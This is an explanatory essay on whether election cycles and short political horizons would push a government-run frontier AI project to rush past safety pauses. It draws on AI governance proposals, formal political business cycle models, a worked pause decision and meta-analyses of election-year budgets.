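# Electoral cycles and short political horizons in government-funded AI development

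## The claim that elections would hurry a government AI project

A government-owned frontier AI project would be an effort, run or controlled by one or more countries, to build the most capable AI systems. None exists yet. Private companies train the leading models, while governments fund research, buy AI services, control chip exports and sometimes test models before release. Several writers on AI policy have worked out what such a project might look like. One advantage they see is that a single public owner could call a pause, a deliberate halt in training or using a system until a stated safety condition is met, which competing companies may not dare to do.

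Elected leaders also face competition. They must win votes by a fixed date, and having results to show by then helps them. A project under their control might therefore move faster and with less checking than its designers intended. If so, the case for public control is much weaker, because leaders with strong reasons to continue the project are unlikely to use their power to stop it.

### The proposals

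The main official proposal for a government AI project is in the *2024 Report to Congress* of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on how trade with China affects national security. The first of its ten key recommendations is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the commission defined as systems that match or exceed human ability in every cognitive domain. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data center companies, and the secretary of defense would give AI-related items a "DX" rating, the highest priority class in American defense procurement. Both measures are meant to increase the project's speed and scale, and neither provides for stopping it. All 12 commissioners voted for the report.

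Michael Kuiken, who proposed the idea to the other commissioners, told Axios (2025) that the government would have to contract the work to AI companies, as he said it had done with industry for the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. Asked about loss of human control, Kuiken acknowledged that there were risks along the way and said he would rather the American government have the capability than the Chinese government. Randall Schriver, the commission's vice chair, said complacency would concern him more than too little regulation.

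"Government-owned" is a loose term. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Barnett and Scher (2025) mention three routes to a national project: nationalizing the companies, building a separate state project, or forming a public-private partnership. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) adds that the president might use the Defense Production Act to make companies accept contracts and to monopolize the necessary computing power. This could have much the same effect as nationalization, though lawyers dispute how far the act extends. The influence of elections depends on whether officials who answer to a political leader decide what the project trains and when.

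The events of 2026 do not meet that test, because holding shares in AI companies or coordinating federal work on AI does not by itself put a government in charge of a training run. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reported that in June President Trump and Senator Bernie Sanders were both open to partial public ownership of AI companies. *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic* (Stan, 2026) reported that in October Trump said of taking stakes in the two companies, "I might. Maybe I could do that." Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI, but he had not said what powers it would have, according to *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026).

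### Why a single owner might find it easier to stop

Hastings-Woodhouse starts from the safety policies that AI companies have already published, which list capabilities at which a company would halt development or add safeguards. A company that halts alone falls behind its competitors, and Hastings-Woodhouse cites a clause in Anthropic's policy that let the company lower its own required safeguards if a less cautious developer was outpacing it. A single state project could adopt one set of "pause thresholds" and would have no domestic rival with looser ones.

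Under the proposed design, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, though longer halts would need more senior approval. The president could also order a halt. The technical teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is safe enough for the next step, before training, after the first stage of training, before internal use and before each grant of new permissions. Each of these checkpoints is a safety gate, a point that a program may not pass until stated evidence satisfies a named body. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone will be able to write a watertight safety case for very advanced models by the time a project can train them, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. On that view, a leader would have to decide whether to pause at many gates, some of which would fall in election years.

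The philosopher William MacAskill makes a related argument for a joint project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). A coalition of democracies, including the United States, would run the project and ban frontier training outside it. MacAskill argues that even a short monopoly would let the project slow down while AI systems were rapidly improving their successors, and thinks that being able to pause for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable. The project would get far enough ahead to do this partly by moving faster at first, funding training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. MacAskill accepts that AGI would arrive earlier in exchange for the ability to stop and start, but holds this view tentatively and worries about bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power.

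The order of events in that plan matters politically because the fast phase, which produces things a government can announce, comes first. The slow phase comes later, possibly under another government, and its benefit is preventing an accident.

Barnett and Scher agree that a halt might be simpler to arrange with fewer developers, but they consider a national project too dangerous to recommend because they expect it to rush. One research question they leave open is how to give such a project incentives that let it slow down or halt. A single owner has more capacity to stop than five competing companies, but its monopoly doesn't show that it would be willing to.

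Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson question part of the argument about capacity in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They accept that merging the Western projects would reduce racing among them, but perhaps not by much. Regulation could temper the same rivalry without a merger, teams inside one project can race each other, and competition sometimes pushes companies to outdo one another on safety. A merger could either intensify or ease rivalry with China. Pooled computing power might lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause, but China might centralize in response, and bureaucracy might offset the gain. A government that centralizes in order to beat China may also find it harder to slow down at the crucial time, even with a bigger lead, because it has presented AI development to the public as a race. Their best guess, which they call very uncertain,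 is that centralizing would do net harm, chiefly by concentrating power.

Hadshar and Davidson's political point is close to the claim about elections, but not the same. Foreign rivalry can hurry a project even without pressure from voters. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that a race between states creates pressure to build superintelligent AI before adequate controls are ready. Hastings-Woodhouse concedes that a state project might tolerate some risk of catastrophe, when its tests are inconclusive, for fear that an adversary will overtake it. A dictator would have the same fear, so showing that elections matter would take further evidence, such as haste that follows the political calendar when the rival's progress has not changed. The effects of elections and rivalry are hard to separate in practice, because beating a rival is itself a good campaign issue.

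### Four links from the ballot to the safety decision

The claim about elections is really a chain of four claims, and it fails if any one of them does.

1. The leader's political horizon is shorter than the program. A political horizon is the span of time over which a leader expects to gain or lose from a decision. A president with two years left may never see the benefit of a delay that pays off in six.
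2. Some audience rewards visible results. Voters are the obvious one, but a party, donors or a superior can play the same part. Credit-claiming means acting or announcing so that such an audience attributes a good result to oneself.
3. The leader can change the pace, by moving money, setting dates, replacing managers or giving orders.
4. The pressure reaches safety decisions. Schedule pressure is pressure to meet a date that leads people to shorten, skip or reinterpret checks.

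People who find the claim obvious are usually thinking of the leader's short horizon and the political reward, which are both plausible. The later steps are less certain. A leader may be able to bring forward the opening of a data center but not a research result. Or the whole program may hurry while the people who sign off on safety keep to their own timetable. Four steps can each be likely without the conclusion being likely. If, purely for illustration, each step had an 80 percent chance of holding and the steps were independent, all four would hold about 41 percent of the time. The true figure could be a good deal higher, because the steps are probably not independent. A leader who badly wants the credit will also try harder to get control of the schedule.

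Political pressure to hurry a project does not require an election. An appointed minister who hopes for promotion within three years also has a short horizon and an audience to impress. Elections add a date that everyone knows in advance and nobody in the project can move.

### Three rival claims

Some people who study government would expect public ownership to slow the work down, perhaps more than safety requires, because of blame avoidance. This means choosing the option one is least likely to be criticized for, even if that means giving up possible gains. A president can blame a private company when its model causes harm, but not when the model is the government's own. A cautious leader might therefore order more tests, ask for another review or leave the decision to a successor. But leaders can also fear blame for falling behind, which was roughly Schriver's worry about complacency,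 and then the same motive speeds up the work. The effect depends largely on which failure the public would find easier to see.

Another rival claim is that elections would make a project stop and start, because new leaders cancel, rename or redirect what their predecessors began. Such a stop is not a pause in the sense given above, because no safety condition governs when it ends, and it may do harm if the safety staff leave in the meantime. The usual defense is lock-in, which means making a program hard to cancel through contracts, treaties, construction or jobs. But a contract that penalizes a hostile successor for cancelling the work may also penalize a worried president for suspending it. The multiyear contracts that the commission asked for could have this effect unless they included a right to pause.

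The remaining claim is that institutions can insulate a project from electoral pressure through rules that keep money or decisions out of the reach of whoever holds office. The oversight board with binding authority that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes is an example. If insulation works, even a very short-sighted leader cannot rush a safety gate. Hadshar and Davidson's Forethought note contains a reason for doubt. Checks and balances inside a single project are a matter of policy, so a government can abandon them more easily than it could remove the checks between competitors, who must restrain each other to survive. Barnett and Scher are a little more hopeful about ordinary government, and list bureaucracy, civilian advisers, public input and cautious leadership among the factors that might make a national project less likely to race.

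These claims can all be true of one program at different times. A government might announce a target before an election, grow nervous after a test goes badly, and lose office before deciding what to do.

### Why the evidence is indirect

No government has taken a frontier AI project through an election, so researchers cannot compare safety decisions before and after one and have to reason from theory and from other programs. Economists have long studied two related ideas. A political business cycle is a rise and fall in the economy that governments cause by acting with the next election in mind. A political budget cycle is the same pattern in public spending, taxes and deficits. Both concern whether leaders respond to the election calendar, and evidence that they do would not establish that they would cut short a safety test.

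| Kind of evidence | What it bears on | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Formal models of leaders who seek re-election | Whether short horizons and a wish for credit are enough, in logic, to produce haste | How large the effect is in a real program |
| Budget statistics | Whether governments shift money as elections approach | Whether extra money speeds up research or weakens checks |
| Studies of voters | Which results an audience rewards, and which failures it punishes | How voters would judge an AI project they barely understand |
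| Histories of programs with political deadlines | Whether a leader's date reached engineers and regulators | Whether foreign rivalry would have caused the same hurry |
| Multinational science | Whether partners with different election dates restrain one another | Whether they would still do so with military power at stake |
| Today's government AI programs | What leaders promise, and for when | How they would treat a dangerous system of their own |

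The historical cases are the most vivid of these and need the most care. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) finds comparisons with nuclear weapons throughout American AI policy, and quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, calling the AI race "Manhattan Project 2." One difference Gibbons stresses is that the harm from a released AI model can come later, from the many people who use it, while the harm from a nuclear weapon follows directly from one decision to launch. The programs to build the bomb and land on the moon also had a clear finish, whereas the people running an AI project would have to decide whether each new model was safe to train or use.

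The effect of elections may also depend on whether the project is secret. The Manhattan Project was secret until the bomb fell on Hiroshima, so no president could have won votes with it beforehand, whereas Apollo was public from the start. A government AI project might be either. If it were secret, politicians would gain less support from voters for it, but outsiders would also be less able to scrutinize its schedule.

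Statistics are least useful for showing whether a hurried schedule weakened a safety decision, because budgets do not record shortened tests. That evidence has to come from minutes, memos and testimony, which survive in quantity mostly where something went wrong and an inquiry collected them. Programs that hurried without a serious failure leave a thinner record, as do programs in which an official quietly refused to be hurried.

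## Formal models of leaders who face re-election

A formal model of politics specifies what leaders want, what voters can see and when the vote takes place, and then derives what a leader would do. Economists built most of the models below to explain inflation, budgets and debt, and political scientists built one to explain wars. None includes an AI project, but in each a leader weighs a benefit that comes before leaving office against a benefit or harm that comes later. A leader deciding whether to pause AI development would face much the same choice. The models lead to different conclusions about whether such a leader hurries.

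### Voters with short memories

In 1975 the economist William Nordhaus published the model that started modern research on political business cycles. In the model, the government cares only about re-election. Voters judge it on past unemployment and inflation, and they remember recent months better than earlier ones. Just before an election, the government temporarily lowers unemployment by letting prices rise faster than people expect. Afterwards it brings inflation down by causing a recession, which voters have partly forgotten by the next election.

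Dubois (2016), in *Political Business Cycles 40 Years after Nordhaus*, reduces the model to two periods, with an election at the end of the second. Output in each period equals its normal level plus γ times the gap between actual and expected inflation, and people expect last period's inflation to continue. The government loses support in two ways: *l* times the square of any shortfall in output from a target, and *m* times the inflation rate. Its standing on election day is

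V = V₁ / (1 + ρ) + V₂

where V₁ and V₂ are the support it earns in the two periods and ρ is the rate at which voters forget. Under the government's best plan, output in the election period exceeds output in the earlier period by *m*(1 + ρ) / (2*l*γ). The faster voters forget, the bigger the swing.

The swing persists even when ρ is zero and voters remember everything. Inflation in the earlier period raises the inflation people expect in the election period, which makes a boom harder to produce. Inflation in the election period has the same effect on the period after it, but the government ignores this because it plans only up to election day. Forgetful voters make the cycle larger, but a horizon that ends at the election is enough to produce one. By the same logic, a leader could disregard the risk of an AI accident that can happen only after the election, even if voters had perfect memories.

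The usual objection, that voters are not so easily fooled, has less force for an AI project, because voters would know far less about its dangers than the people running it. *Alternative Approaches to the Political Business Cycle* (Nordhaus, 1989) describes "ultrarational" voters, who know everything the parties know, look ahead and forget nothing. They would see through a pre-election boom, so no party would bother to create one.

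A more important weakness here is that governments do not directly control research breakthroughs, just as they do not directly control unemployment or inflation. Dubois reports that researchers have found much more convincing signs of election timing in the things governments do control, such as taxes and transfers.

### Spending that voters can see

Kenneth Rogoff's *Equilibrium Political Budget Cycles* (1990) models the election-year distortion without assuming that voters are forgetful. Leaders in the model differ in competence, meaning how much they can provide from a given amount of tax, and a leader learns their own competence before the public does. Voters see some kinds of spending at once but see the results of public investment only after the election, so an incumbent who wants to look competent moves money from investment into more visible spending. Even voters who understand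 this can learn about the incumbent's competence from the spending, because a competent leader can increase visible spending more easily than a wasteful one.

For AI, this predicts less long-term research before an election. Governments would move money from projects that need five years to demonstrations, public services and grants. Safety research would be especially vulnerable because its benefit is often a prevented accident, which voters can't easily see. Frontier work might therefore slow while the checks on it also weakened, which is a different danger from a general rush to develop AI.

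The prediction depends on which spending voters notice. *Electoral effects on the composition of public spending and revenue* (Morozumi, Veiga and Veiga, 2014) finds that governments in mature democracies move money from capital spending to grants in election years, but studies of other countries find the reverse. *Political cycles in public expenditure* (Bove, Efthyvoulou and Navas, 2016) mentions one explanation for the mixed results: people disagree about which kind of spending is more visible. A data center counts as capital spending, but a leader can publicize it years before it is used to train any models.

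Bove and colleagues also build a model in which voters see the whole budget but not the leader's real priorities. In peacetime, voters prefer welfare spending to military spending, while politicians of every party want more military spending than voters do. Before an election, the incumbent shifts money towards welfare to appear to share voters' priorities. When the country is involved in a conflict, voters care more about defense, so the incumbent shifts less money. A frontier AI project inside a defense budget might therefore lose funding before an election in peacetime but keep it when voters feel threatened. If so, the election's effect on the project would depend partly on foreign rivalry.

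### Binding a successor

Other models concern a government that expects to lose. It cannot choose its successor's policies, but it can leave behind obligations that limit them.

*A Positive Theory of Fiscal Deficits and Government Debt in a Democracy* (Alesina and Tabellini, 1987) models two parties that want to spend public money on different things. In the two-period version, the party in office decides how much to borrow, knowing its probability of winning the next election. Debt means higher taxes later, which hurt the party's supporters whoever governs. Debt also leaves less to spend on public goods, but this hurts the party only if it wins, because its rival would have spent the money on something the party considers worthless. The less likely the party is to win, the less it expects to lose from this lower spending, so it borrows more. A planner sure of staying in office would balance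 the budget.

Borrowing also tends to grow with the distance between the parties. But Alesina and Tabellini show that the result can reverse when both parties value both kinds of spending and neither kind has a required minimum. If a government short of money cuts its less favored program hardest, an incumbent who expects to lose runs a surplus to leave the rival well funded, because the rival would otherwise make the deepest cuts to the incumbent's favorite program.

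*Why a Stubborn Conservative Would Run a Deficit* (Persson and Svensson, 1989) models parties that disagree about how much the government should spend in total. A conservative government that knows a bigger spender will replace it can borrow to limit what its successor can spend. If it is stubborn enough, in the sense the model defines, it borrows more than it would if it were staying in power. A leader hostile to an AI project could likewise borrow to leave a successor too little money to expand it.

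Durable projects, like debt, can bind a leader's successor. Glazer (1989), in *Politics and the choice of durability*, showed that a government unsure whether later governments will support a program favors durable projects. In an AI project, this would mean choosing buildings, power plants and long contracts over work that needs new approval every year. Glazer and Proost (2008), in *Signaling Commitment by Excessive Spending*, find a similar outcome with a different motive. A policy often works better when businesses trust the leader to go through with it, and a leader who values a project highly can prove it by committing to a minimum amount of spending, even if cancelling would then be wasteful. A leader who expected to win re-election might do this to persuade chip suppliers to expand.

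These models predict that incumbents will commit early and make a project expensive to stop, but they do not directly predict skipped tests. Their assumptions may also not hold for an AI project. Alesina and Tabellini assume that every government honors its predecessor's debts, whereas a contract may let a new government cancel the project at little cost. And if both parties want the project to continue, the incumbent has little reason to make it expensive to stop.

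### Gambling for resurrection

Downs and Rocke (1994), in *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection*, analyze foreign interventions, where a head of state usually knows much more than the public. Suppose a war is going badly and voters will remove the leader if it ends now. Fighting on offers a small chance of a victory that would save the leader's career. If the war gets worse, voters remove the leader, as they would have done anyway, so the extra loss falls on the country and hardly affects the leader. A leader in this position will take risks that a secure one would refuse.

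Bove and colleagues cite work by Hess and Orphanides, who argue that an incumbent who has handled the economy poorly has a reason to start a conflict, in order to show ability as a war leader. An AI breakthrough could give a government with few other achievements a similar way to show its ability.

Kräkel, Nieken and Przemeck (2009) modeled a contest in which a challenger chooses a more or less risky program and both candidates then decide how much to spend on campaigning. They found that a stronger candidate, not only a weaker one, may prefer risk, for example to head off an expensive campaign by both sides, and they tested the theory in a laboratory experiment. However, the risk they studied came from the choice of political program, which involves a different kind of loss from an accident.

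### A worked decision about a pause

An example with invented numbers shows how these mechanisms combine. A leader has an even chance of winning the next election. If the AI project continues, it will produce a breakthrough before the vote, and announcing it will add 4 percentage points to the leader's chance of winning. An accident before the vote would subtract 30 points. A pause would prevent any accident and postpone the breakthrough, but would not itself gain or lose votes. For now, the leader cares only about winning.

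If the risk of an accident before the vote is 5 percent, continuing has an expected loss of 1.5 points (5 percent of 30) and a gain of 4, so the leader continues. At 15 percent the expected loss is 4.5 points, so the leader pauses. The expected loss equals the gain when the risk is 4/30, or about 13 percent. The same election can therefore push the same leader to continue the project or to pause it, depending on whether the risk is below or above that level.

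Now suppose the total risk is still 15 percent, but only 3 percentage points of it fall before the vote and 12 after. The expected electoral loss drops to 0.9 points, so the leader continues, even though the project is as dangerous as when the leader paused. This leader would accept a total risk of up to about 67 percent if one fifth of it fell before the vote.

Harm can affect an election only if voters learn of it before they vote. An accident in September that stays secret until December has no effect on a November election. AI projects may often bring credit before the vote and harm after it, because a government can announce a new model on the day it is ready, while the harm by users that Gibbons described may come later.

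A leader who hopes to stay in office has some reason to care about the later harm too. Suppose a leader still in office would find an accident in the next term as bad as losing 30 points now, while one who has left wouldn't mind it. With an even chance of winning, the 12 percent risk of a later accident counts as a loss of 1.8 points (half of 3.6). Adding the 0.9 from before the vote gives 2.7, so the leader still continues. With a 90 percent chance of winning, the later risk counts as 3.24 points, the total is 4.14 and the leader pauses. The same reasoning explains debt in Alesina and Tabellini, where leaders weigh future costs in proportion to their chance of still being in office when those costs fall due.

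A likely loser also has less to fear from an accident before the vote. A leader with a 10 percent chance of winning can lose at most 10 points, not 30. Continuing raises the chance to 14 percent if all goes well and cuts it to zero if there is an accident. At the 15 percent risk that made the evenly placed leader pause, the likely loser continues, because continuing gives an 11.9 percent chance of winning and pausing gives 10 percent. By contrast, the announcement can add very little to the chances of a leader who is almost certain to win.

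| Chance of winning after a pause | If the project continues without an accident | If there is an accident before the vote | Highest risk before the vote at which continuing helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 100% | 72% | about 7% |
| 50% | 54% | 24% | about 13% |
| 10% | 14% | 0% | about 29% |

The top row fits Dinkel's point, as reported by Dubois, that a government sure of victory has no need to create a boom. The bottom row is a mild case of Downs and Rocke's gamble. The leader in the closest race falls between the two. A close race therefore need not produce the most reckless decision, even though it gives the leader the most reason to care about votes.

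### Assumptions that decide the answer

Small changes to the example can reverse the decision. If continuing gives only an even chance of having the breakthrough by election day, the expected gain is 2 points, and the evenly placed leader pauses if the risk before the vote is above about 7 percent. If the leader can win the votes without further training, by announcing something the project has already achieved, the electoral case for continuing disappears.

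Voters may also react to the pause. If they saw it as weakness and the leader lost 2 points, the leader would accept a risk of up to 20 percent before pausing. If they rewarded the caution with 2 points, the limit would be about 7 percent. Determining which case applies requires evidence about what voters reward and punish.

Most leaders presumably care about something besides winning. Nordhaus thinks it more persuasive to assume that parties want both office and particular results, and gives each a weight. In the example, a leader might consider any accident, before or after the vote, as bad as losing another 30 points. That adds 4.5 points to the expected loss from a 15 percent total risk, enough to justify a pause however the risk is spread over time. Concern for results can also lead a leader to continue despite losing votes, for example if they believe that a rival country is about to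 overtake the project.

The least realistic assumption may be that the leader knows the risk. The evenly placed leader continues at a 5 percent risk and pauses at 15 percent, but technical staff may be unable to tell the two apart. The leader then has a motive to believe the lower figure and to prefer advisers who supply it. Voters could not easily object, because they would have even less information. A leader who wants votes could therefore weaken a safety gate without anyone openly deciding to ignore a danger.

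### Leaders who choose the date or cannot run again

Some prime ministers can call an election early. Dubois describes research on governments that wait for good economic news and then hold the vote, instead of trying to create a boom. A government with that power could let its AI researchers work at their own speed and call the election soon after a breakthrough, which would reduce schedule pressure on the project. But the vote would also come before much of the danger became apparent, so more of the harm would fall after the election, in the period the leader can disregard.

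A leader in a final term cannot be re-elected, so both the 4 points and the 30 points drop out of the calculation. If the leader cares half as much about victory for the party's next candidate as about their own re-election, the stakes become 2 points and 15 points. The ratio is the same, so the leader still pauses when the risk reaches about 13 percent. But with less at stake in votes, other motives can more easily determine the decision. A president who wants to be remembered for the breakthrough needs it by the last day of the term instead of election day. One who fears being remembered for a disaster may pause at a much lower risk, including the risk of a disaster after leaving office.

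Nordhaus's 1975 article, according to Dubois, held that shorter or fewer terms would leave a government without the time to create a cycle. Such limits would remove the motive to manipulate events for votes, but the fear of losing office can also restrain a leader. Bove and colleagues report that Conconi and co-authors found that pairs of democracies in which at least one leader could not run again fought as often as pairs that included an autocracy, and that conflicts were less likely during a leader's first term. War is a poor comparison for an AI training run because voters usually see the harm from a war quickly. Fear of losing office would restrain a leader less if the danger appeared only after the vote, because even a leader who could run again would have little electoral reason to avoid it.

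## Statistics on public spending around elections

If leaders plan only as far as the next vote, government budgets should look different when a vote is near. Economists have looked for the difference mainly with panel studies, which follow many countries over many years and compare each country's budget around elections with the same country's budget at other times. In simplified form, a typical study estimates

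Δy = δE + past spending + state of the economy + country effect + year effect + error

where Δy is the change in spending as a share of the economy, and E equals 1 around an election and 0 otherwise. The coefficient δ is then the extra change in spending that goes with an election. The country effect removes lasting differences between countries, and the year effect removes shocks that hit all of them at once, such as a financial crisis.

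Comparing budgets in election years with those in other years is fair only if the budget did not influence the date of the vote. If a government calls an early election during a boom, the election can appear to have caused the high tax receipts, so several studies separate scheduled elections from early ones.

### Two readings of the same literature

These studies often contradict one another, so economists have combined them in meta-analyses, which treat each published estimate as one observation. Philips (2016), in *Seeing the forest through the trees*, collected 1,198 estimates from 88 peer-reviewed studies that appeared between 2000 and 2015. Because the studies used different units, Philips converted each result into a partial correlation. This runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely the budget follows the election after allowing for the study's other variables:

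r = t / √(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients.

The average partial correlation with elections was about 0.05 for spending, −0.05 for revenue and −0.11 for the budget balance. In election years, governments spend slightly more, collect slightly less and run larger deficits. These relationships are weak. A partial correlation of 0.05 means that elections account for 0.25 percent of the variation that the other variables leave unexplained, and one of −0.11 means about 1.2 percent. Philips also found publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to favor striking results, but the cycle remained statistically significant after a correction for it.

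In *Political Budget Cycles*, Mandon and Cazals (2019) analysed 1,037 regressions from 46 studies and found little, if any, systematic evidence that national leaders manipulate budgets to win re-election. They found much clearer evidence that researchers selectively report results showing such manipulation, although this bias had diminished over 25 years.

Their method appears in an earlier draft, *Political Budget Cycles* (Cazals and Mandon, 2016), which used 1,331 estimates from 57 papers. Small studies give imprecise estimates, with large standard errors. If researchers report everything they find, the imprecise estimates should scatter evenly around the precise ones. If they hold back results that miss the usual threshold for statistical significance, a less precise study has to show a larger effect before anyone sees it. The draft tests for this with

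r = β₀ + β₁ × SE

where SE is the standard error. A β₁ different from zero indicates selective reporting, and β₀ is the effect that a perfectly precise study would find. Cazals and Mandon estimated β₁ at between 0.64 and 0.92 and β₀ at between 0.021 and 0.033, depending on the specification. Taking 0.8 and 0.03 as examples, a study with a standard error of 0.05 would report an effect of 0.07, and more than half of that would come from selection. The t-statistics in the literature also bunched around 2, the conventional threshold, which the draft considers hard to put down to coincidence.

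The estimates in the two meta-analyses differ less than their conclusions do. Philips's average for spending is about 0.05, and the corrected effect in the 2016 draft is roughly half that. Both find the most consistent evidence in the budget balance, but the draft finds no robust effect on spending or revenue separately.

Some of the remaining gap comes from the choice of studies. Almost half of Philips's estimates come from studies of a single country, and nearly two fifths concern city, state or provincial elections, where Philips found that spending cycles tend to be stronger. Cazals and Mandon included only studies comparing national budgets across at least two countries. They also included unpublished papers, which Philips left out. Both choices would likely lower their estimate of the effect.

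The two versions of the second meta-analysis also reach different conclusions. The 2016 draft concluded that leaders do manipulate budgets, but that scholars significantly exaggerate how much. The 2019 article, which included fewer regressions, found almost no systematic effect. When the true effect is this small, whether it appears in the results can depend on the rules for including studies. De Haan, Ohnsorge and Yu (2023), in *Election-Induced Fiscal Policy Cycles in Emerging Market and Developing Economies*, read both meta-analyses as evidence of cycles that are statistically significant but economically small. That description fits Philips and the 2016 draft better than the 2019 article.

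Effects can be large in particular places even when the average is small. Brender and Drazen (2005), in *Political budget cycles in new versus established democracies*, found that the budget cycle seen in large samples of countries came from new democracies and disappeared when these were removed. De Haan and colleagues found that, in 104 emerging and developing economies from 1993 to 2022, deficits and spending, both excluding interest payments, rose around elections by 0.6 and 0.5 percentage points of GDP, respectively.

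De Haan and colleagues found similar effects in democracies and in non-democracies that hold elections, so the pattern does not seem to depend on whether the leader could lose. An autocrat may spend before an election to show public support or discourage rivals. Neither result suggests that an established democracy, the kind of country MacAskill has in mind for a joint AI project, would greatly increase its total spending before a vote. Such a government could still move money between programs.

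### What the money buys

Rogoff's model predicts a shift from investment to spending whose results voters see at once. Katsimi and Sarantides (2012), in *Do elections affect the composition of fiscal policy in developed, established democracies?*, looked for this shift in 19 rich democracies between 1972 and 1999. Elections led governments to move money from public investment to current spending, such as wages and subsidies, and investment fell as a share of GDP. Total spending and the deficit did not follow an electoral cycle. Revenue fell because governments collected less in direct taxes. These patterns appeared only with elections held on schedule. Early elections seemed to go with larger deficits and no change in the mix of spending.

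Morozumi and colleagues, using data on up to 107 countries from 1975 to 2010, found that mature democracies shifted spending towards grants in election years without changing total spending. Where total spending did rise before elections, the increase was mainly in current spending. Philips's meta-analysis is less clear. It found no effect of elections on capital or current spending that was distinguishable from zero, and its strongest result was for grants between levels of government.

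More recent European data show the opposite pattern for investment. In *Exploring Political Budget Cycles in the EU-27*, Afonso, Alves and Silva Leal (2026) used quarterly figures for the 27 EU countries from 2000 to 2024. In the election quarter and the three quarters before it, spending excluding interest payments was 0.49 percentage points of GDP higher relative to other periods, or about €4.9 billion in an economy of €1 trillion. Revenue did not change significantly. They measured each change against the same quarter a year earlier and checked the results using quarter-to-quarter changes.

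| Type of spending | Election effect, year-on-year changes (points of GDP) | Election effect, quarter-on-quarter changes (points of GDP) |
|---|---|---|
| All spending before interest | 0.49 | 0.36 |
| Transfers and other spending | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Public investment | 0.09 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Public employees' pay | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Goods and services the government uses up | 0.03 | 0.03 |

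Investment accounts for about a fifth of the increase, but the estimate is uncertain, with a margin of error from roughly zero to 0.19 points. The effect is no longer statistically significant in the quarterly check. Afonso and colleagues suggest that public investment may follow medium-term plans more than short-term political incentives. Using other definitions of the election period, they found that some of the increase in investment began before the election year.

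The two studies differ in their samples as well as their results. The European sample includes many formerly communist countries, which were fairly new democracies in 2000, and it begins the year after the older sample ends. Quarterly data can also show changes that annual totals hide. If a government raised investment two years before a vote and cut it in the final months, the period chosen for comparison would determine whether this counted as a rise or a fall.

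Elections may also affect some kinds of investment differently from others. Katsimi and Sarantides cite research on Portuguese municipalities between 1979 and 2001, which found that elections raised investment in visible items such as buildings and reduced it in less visible ones such as machinery and equipment. A national AI program could follow the same pattern, with money for a new data center before the vote and less for the chips, security and testing equipment inside it. No one has tested this in national AI programs, though, and a large chip order may be visible enough for a leader to announce.

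If the early start that Afonso and colleagues report is real, political pressure on construction would begin well before the campaign. After elections in the developing economies that de Haan and colleagues studied, governments reversed only part of the pre-election increase in spending, mainly by cutting capital projects. An AI project that expanded before an election could therefore face cuts soon after it, even if the same government stayed in power.

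Like Katsimi and Sarantides, Afonso and colleagues found these effects only around elections held on schedule. American presidential elections have fixed dates, so a president can plan the budget around them years ahead.

### Defense budgets

Several proposals would put frontier AI under a defense ministry or treat it as a military priority, and defense budgets do not follow the general pattern. In a 2013 draft, Bove and colleagues studied 22 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, from 1988 to 2008. They found that governments favored social spending over military spending at election times, as theory predicts for peacetime voters. NATO members cut defense spending in the year before the election, and other countries cut it in the election year. Potrafke, an economist at Germany's ifo Institute, also found somewhat lower defense spending in election years in OECD countries,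 especially in federal states.

The evidence is less clear on whether a threat weakens this effect. Bove and colleagues' model implies that it does, so the cuts should be larger once researchers exclude countries involved in conflict. The 2013 draft reported that result, but the 2014 version reported a smaller effect after the exclusion.

Klomp (2023), in *Political budget cycles in military expenditures*, combined more than 200 estimates and found that elections have a weak negative effect on military spending. Klomp found no sign of publication bias, and argues that this is because theory allows for either a rise or a fall, so researchers can publish both.

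The exceptions to Klomp's average matter more for AI. Elections tended to raise military spending in countries where the arms industry is politically influential and economically important, and in countries with serious security risks. They also tended to raise it during the Cold War and lower it afterwards. Most countries import their weapons, so a larger defense budget creates few jobs for their voters. According to Klomp, seven countries account for more than 80 percent of arms market revenue: the United States, Britain, Russia, China, France, Germany and Italy.

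A frontier AI project would probably resemble these exceptions, because it would need large domestic suppliers and its supporters already describe it as a contest with a dangerous rival. Klomp's evidence suggests that an election would be more likely to increase such a project's budget than to cut it. However, a large arms industry, serious threats and Cold War rivalry often occurred together, so the evidence cannot separate their effects.

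Research on the United States shows how a president might move money without changing the budget. In *The impact of US elections on US defense industry*, Balestra and Caruso report that the military revenues of 103 American defense manufacturers from 1996 to 2022 grew more slowly in the year before a presidential election and faster in the election year. Their explanation is that a government has to approve spending a year ahead to get an economic benefit by election day. But the period includes only seven presidential elections, and those of 2008 and 2020 coincided with a financial crisis and a pandemic.

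Balestra and Caruso also describe work by DeRouen and Heo, who found that the Pentagon awarded more in prime contracts in election years. Congress has already appropriated this money, so a president can influence the timing of the contracts without another vote. Other researchers found no regular election effect in the American defense budget as a whole. Both findings can be true, because a government can change when it awards a contract without changing the annual total. The multiyear contracts that the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed for AI could give a president the same influence over timing.

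### Research budgets

Direct tests of whether election dates affect public research budgets are hard to find. The closest evidence concerns the type of electoral system, the party in power and the state of the economy.

Across 25 OECD countries between 1981 and 2014, governments elected under majoritarian rules, as in Britain and the United States, budgeted more for research than those elected under proportional representation. Countries with proportional systems divided the money among more objectives. This suggests electoral rules influence research budgets, but it does not show that those budgets rise or fall as a vote approaches. The comparison also rests on only four majoritarian countries: Britain, Canada, the United States and, until it changed its system in 1996, New Zealand.

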